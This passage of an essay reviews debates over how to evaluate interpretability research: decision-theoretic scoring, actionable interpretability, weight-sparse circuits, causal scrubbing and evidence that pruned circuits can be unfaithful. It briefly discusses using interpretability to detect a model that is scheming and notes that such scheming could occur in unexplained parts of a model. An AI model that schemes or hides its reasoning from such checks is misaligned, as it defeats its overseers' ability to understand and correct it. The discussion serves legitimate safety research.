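Bau (2025) answered the team in *In Defense of Curiosity* with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600, Venetian craftsmen made lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. A few years later, Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope, which the city's senators valued for spotting distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, though there was no practical reason to look there, and saw moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is, since researchers can now take apart a second example of intelligence.

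A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to shed light on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the story to explain Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The revised story is closer to Lindsey's way of working than to research without any test, because Galileo had no application in mind but did have a question that an observation could help answer. Bau also wants more research that helps people learn from AI, and a detector that performs well but explains nothing would not do that.

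#### Whether results crowd out understanding

Another criticism is that the pursuit of good results will gradually crowd out understanding, because researchers who study a model's internals have to compete with people who do not. The team's distinction between methods and understanding partly answers this by giving explanations a separate standard. But funders and reviewers have to respect the distinction, and a rise from 0% to 8% is much easier to report than a better account of why a model behaves as it does.

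The main example also fits the criticism. Google DeepMind's team says that the steering of Sonnet 4.5 was not interpretability, because the researchers used the model's internals for control rather than understanding. The team now includes in its scope any work that involves either a model's internals or an explanation of its behaviour, whatever people call it. Researchers who mainly want to make AI safe lose nothing if a simple method works, but they may later need an explanation that nobody had a reason to look for. The bundling problem is a small example, because knowing what the vector represents would help to settle what the experiment measured.

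#### What counts as a concrete task

Jessica Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, objects that people who call for concrete tasks rarely define them. If auditors have to decide whether a model was trained on toxic text, their results depend on what they can see, how common such models are, and how the researchers score mistakes. She proposes that researchers specify:

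- the possible states of the world, such as toxic or clean training data;
- the actions available, such as flagging the model or not;
- the information that the person receives before deciding;
- a rule that scores each action in each state;
- the true probabilities that connect the information with the states.

They can then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the information and without it. Suppose 30% of the models had toxic training data and auditors are scored on accuracy. Without the information, the best an auditor can do is never flag a model, which is right 70% of the time. If an ideal auditor with all the information would reach only 74%, the task is a poor test, because no explanation could add more than four points. If the ideal auditor would reach 95% and real auditors reach 80%, the real auditors have gained 10 of the 25 points available.

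Hullman adds that, for typical explanations, this upper limit does not depend on the method. An explanation is calculated from the model, so it can help people use information the model already contains but cannot add any. This is clearest when the ideal auditor knows the model completely. In a real audit, the auditor does not already know the model's inner workings, so activations may reveal something that a few prompts and answers do not.

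Her framework also shows a gap in the Sonnet 4.5 example. The unknown state is how the model would behave in real use, and without the true answer, nobody can score the steered result as more or less accurate than the original 0%. The experiment gives a good reason to distrust the original test but does not provide a replacement measurement. Accuracy can be scored in artificial models with known hidden behaviour, though these models are less realistic.

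#### Actionable interpretability

In May 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues from several universities and companies proposed a broader standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They argue that researchers should judge interpretability by whether its insights lead people to take useful actions they would not otherwise have taken. These actions can concern safety, but they can also include making a model more accurate or helping a doctor decide when to trust it. Orgad and colleagues rate work on how precisely it describes an action and how well it shows that the action helps.

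They object to "grading on a curve", in which researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other, and say that methods that change a model's output should also be compared with prompting and fine-tuning. They want researchers to check that an intervention changes its target without damaging other abilities, and that a finding holds for other models. Their evidence that the field lacks such standards includes a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of the papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

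Their definition requires an insight about the model as well as a useful result, so it excludes the purest cases of displacement, such as a classifier that merely catches more harmful requests. The checklist is less strict, since a researcher can satisfy several items, including the one about beating baselines, without explaining anything.

Orgad and colleagues reply to Bau that they do not expect all research to be useful immediately. One of their examples of success supports his case as well as theirs. Researchers studying how transformers use earlier text discovered induction heads, which later influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model. The discovery was eventually put to use, but a reviewer who required an application at the start would have had none to evaluate.

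## Sparse circuits and the case for measuring understanding directly

A few weeks before Google DeepMind's team announced its pragmatic programme, OpenAI researchers published work that still pursued the goal that team was giving up. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) aimed to explain parts of a model completely, down to its individual weights, the numbers a network learns in training. To make this possible, they trained models that were easier to explain.

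### Models with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to many others. Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many others.

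They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program learns which nodes the model needs, looking for the fewest that keep the loss on the task below a target, usually 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer). A node is a neuron or a single channel that carries information between components. The program fixes the activation of every other node at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation.

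At the same loss, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models that predicted code about equally well. When the researchers deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

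Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It flags each opening bracket, averages the flags over the whole text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers used this explanation to predict particular mistakes. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets. These results are much better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because the explanation led to predictions that could have been wrong.

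These successes are limited. Gao and colleagues explained only three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Their account of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 smaller components. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. The researchers could not yet keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models to ever match the best dense ones.

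They therefore tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones with "bridges", which translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A second experiment had a weaker effect. It may also be possible to find sparse circuits with less compute. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and they trace circuits through these neurons directly.

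### Gao's argument

In December 2025, Leo Gao made the general case for this kind of research in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He described the post as his own opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao compares understanding a model to using a debugger. Programmers can print a few values at a time to find a fault, but each value reveals little and may mislead them, whereas a debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. He expects understanding to have the same advantage when a model's behaviour isn't enough to determine what it is doing, such as whether it is scheming. Understanding should also carry over better to future models, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

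He agrees with the pragmatists that a field needs feedback, but thinks scoring explanations can provide it. He proposes one kind of measure for features and another for circuits.

#### Replacing a feature with its explanation

For features, Gao returns to the idea behind Bills and colleagues' ablation score, which is to replace a feature's real activations with the simulator's predictions and check whether the model still performs as well. With the overly broad explanation "Paris", the simulator would insert false activations wherever the text mentions the city rather than a person, and the model would do worse there if it uses the feature. The test becomes much stricter if researchers replace many features at once, because the errors accumulate.

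#### Causal scrubbing

For circuits, Gao wants to use causal scrubbing or a successor. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) starts from a hypothesis that matches parts of a network to steps in a simple calculation. A program then replaces activations in all the ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and must output whether at least one of the first two is above 3. A researcher hypothesizes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the program can replace A's activation with the one A produces on (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number above 3. It can replace C's activation with one from any input. If the network still answers correctly after many such swaps, the test has not refuted the hypothesis.

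Now suppose that the researcher wrongly thinks A checks for numbers above 5. The program will treat 5 and 2 as equivalent. On the input (5, 0, 7), it may therefore give A an activation from an input that starts with 2, and the network will wrongly answer "no". The score is the share of the network's performance that survives the swaps:

performance recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

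Here L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when the labels are shuffled.

Redwood Research tested a standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model and recovered only 35% of the performance. When the researchers revised the account to let the heads use information from more sources, they recovered 86%. The revision may be a real correction, but a vaguer hypothesis also scores higher because it permits fewer swaps. The hypothesis that every part of the network matters in some way permits no swaps and recovers 100%. Researchers therefore have to consider how specific the hypothesis is when they judge its score.

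Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong explanation. It cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data, so it would not show whether the neuron in Lee and colleagues' imaginary translation model detects doctors or men. A hypothesis can even score higher if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, much as circuits did on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's CPR metric.

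### Room to climb

Gao thinks these measures are flawed but that their flaws do not yet limit the field, because every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone can devise. Researchers can make progress on weaker measures, find their flaws, and move to stricter ones. He points out that people who build more capable models have advanced very quickly with imperfect benchmarks.

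His claim about zero is hard to check because he does not name the measures or give results. It cannot apply to causal scrubbing on every network, since Redwood Research recovered 72% of performance with its most detailed account of a small network that checks parentheses. But the sparse circuits do not pass the full test either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that in early experiments, randomly swapping only the supposedly irrelevant activations damaged their circuits much more than mean ablation did.

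Strict measures that give every method a score of zero are safe from Goodhart's law because researchers cannot use them to compare methods. Researchers have to compare methods with weaker measures, so they will optimise those instead.

### Smaller circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Drori trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. He then ran the pruning program on a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10. The program had apparently assembled a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn.

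In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, which means it mostly used the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on these same-gender sentences, because they predicted the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

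Drori switched from mean ablation to zero ablation early on because zero ablation gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but he later thought mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. This is a clear Goodhart effect, since he chose a method for its score and probably lost some of the faithfulness he cared about. It does not refute Gao and colleagues' circuits, which came from different models and used mean ablation. Gao and colleagues also rejected activation patching because the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, even though it made good scores easier to get. But their argument that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit much more often than they help now looks weaker.

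The problem extends beyond sparse models to cross-layer transcoders, which are networks that learn to imitate a model's computation with sparse features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders can replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of single steps. The replacement matches the model's behaviour but hides how the model produced it.

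### Whether researchers can repair the measures

One commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate so as to make the circuit fail. A circuit that depends on a convenient combination of deletions would then score badly. Drori had tried a different fix. He noticed that pruned models could amplify a weak signal in their final normalisation step, and prevented this by holding the amplification at its original level. The circuits became much larger, and they worked better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another, so identifying this exploit did not immediately lead to a reliable measure.

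Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, offer better evidence for Gao's claims. They had a language model describe the text on which a single weight matters, then removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied. If removing the weight completely raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it in the described text lowers the loss to 2.002, the description recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only in the remaining text should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if the described text recovered at least 75% of the effect and the remaining text at most 25%.

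The language model wrote 100 candidate descriptions per weight, and the researchers kept the best, so some would pass by luck. They therefore tested the winners on new text, and in the strictest version on ten separate samples. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
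| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test lowered every score but made the advantage of sparse models clearer, as Gao would hope from a better measure. Drori's sparse model had 1.6 times as many explained weights as his dense one on the original text and about six times as many on the ten new samples.

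The measure can still accept descriptions that are too broad. It doesn't penalize restoring a weight where it has no effect, so "Paris" could pass as the description of a weight that matters only for people called Paris. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject a description only if it covers more than half of all text. Putting simulated activations into the model, as Gao proposes, would catch more of these errors.

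The longer history of explanation scores supports only part of Gao's argument. Researchers have usually found the flaws in the scores, often quickly, and proposed repairs. But Huang and colleagues found serious errors in high-scoring neuron explanations in 2023, and three years later NeuronScope was still optimising the simulation score. EVAL-X was supposed to expose explanations that encode the answer, but Hsia and colleagues found ways around it. Gao's comparison with capability benchmarks is also too favourable. Users will eventually notice if a model scores well but cannot do the work, whereas a wrong explanation of a circuit may never cause anyone a problem.

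#### Who would choose a stricter test

Gao recognises that authors have little reason to adopt stricter measures, because they would work harder for results that look no more impressive than earlier ones. He wants the field to value rigour more. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, gives a similar explanation for why few people built on it. He says the method is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are unimpressive.

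Shlegeris drew the opposite conclusion from the low scores. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and he is glad that his group stopped trying. He recommends that people who work with model internals measure their methods on downstream tasks. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on many toy models. The sparse circuits are a further advance, but nobody has yet shown that such explanations can be produced for realistic models.

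### Whether full understanding is possible

A commenter on Gao's post argued that full human understanding is unattainable because a model contains too much detail about the world for anyone to hold in mind. Even with plenty of time for each question, a person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that invalidates the answer before being certain of it. If the goal is only to be more confident than other methods allow, the commenter saw little reason to call that ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still supported most of the research Gao wants.

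Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies pursuing it. This possibility is a bigger problem for his goal than for his measures, since a researcher can explain a larger share of a model without ever explaining all of it. It also weakens the claim that such explanations will reveal scheming, because the scheming could happen in the unexplained part.

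A few months earlier, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) answered a broader version of this doubt in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. This is a good reason to try, but it does not show that the explanations will be short enough for people to use.

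Potts also rejects the claim that interpretability has produced no improvements. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found a better ImageNet classifier by visualising what a network responds to. But he admits he has no comparable success to cite in AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and corrected its training and instructions, as far as the public knows without analysing circuits. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. He advises the field to do deeper theoretical work, study phenomena people care about, improve more models, and rely less on safety to justify its work. His defence of understanding still depends partly on practical results.

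### Interpretation as a test of the model

Lee and colleagues ask what interpretation could add to the evaluation of a model, whereas the usual question is how well an interpretability method does on a task. Two models can have the same benchmark score even though one reasons soundly and the other uses a shortcut that will fail on unfamiliar inputs. An accurate account of their mechanisms would distinguish them before the shortcut fails.

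For this to work, they require interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Probing does best, with a clear pass for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. SAEs fail on reproducibility, partly because the features they find depend on the training data. Attention maps, which show how much weight a model's attention heads give to each part of a text, fail all three. These ratings are broad judgements about whole families, and a particular study can do better or worse.

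The account of the bracket circuit comes close to what they want. Gao and colleagues used it to construct long lists and misleading comments that would make the model fail. They would have had no reason to try either if they had tested the model only on ordinary short lists.
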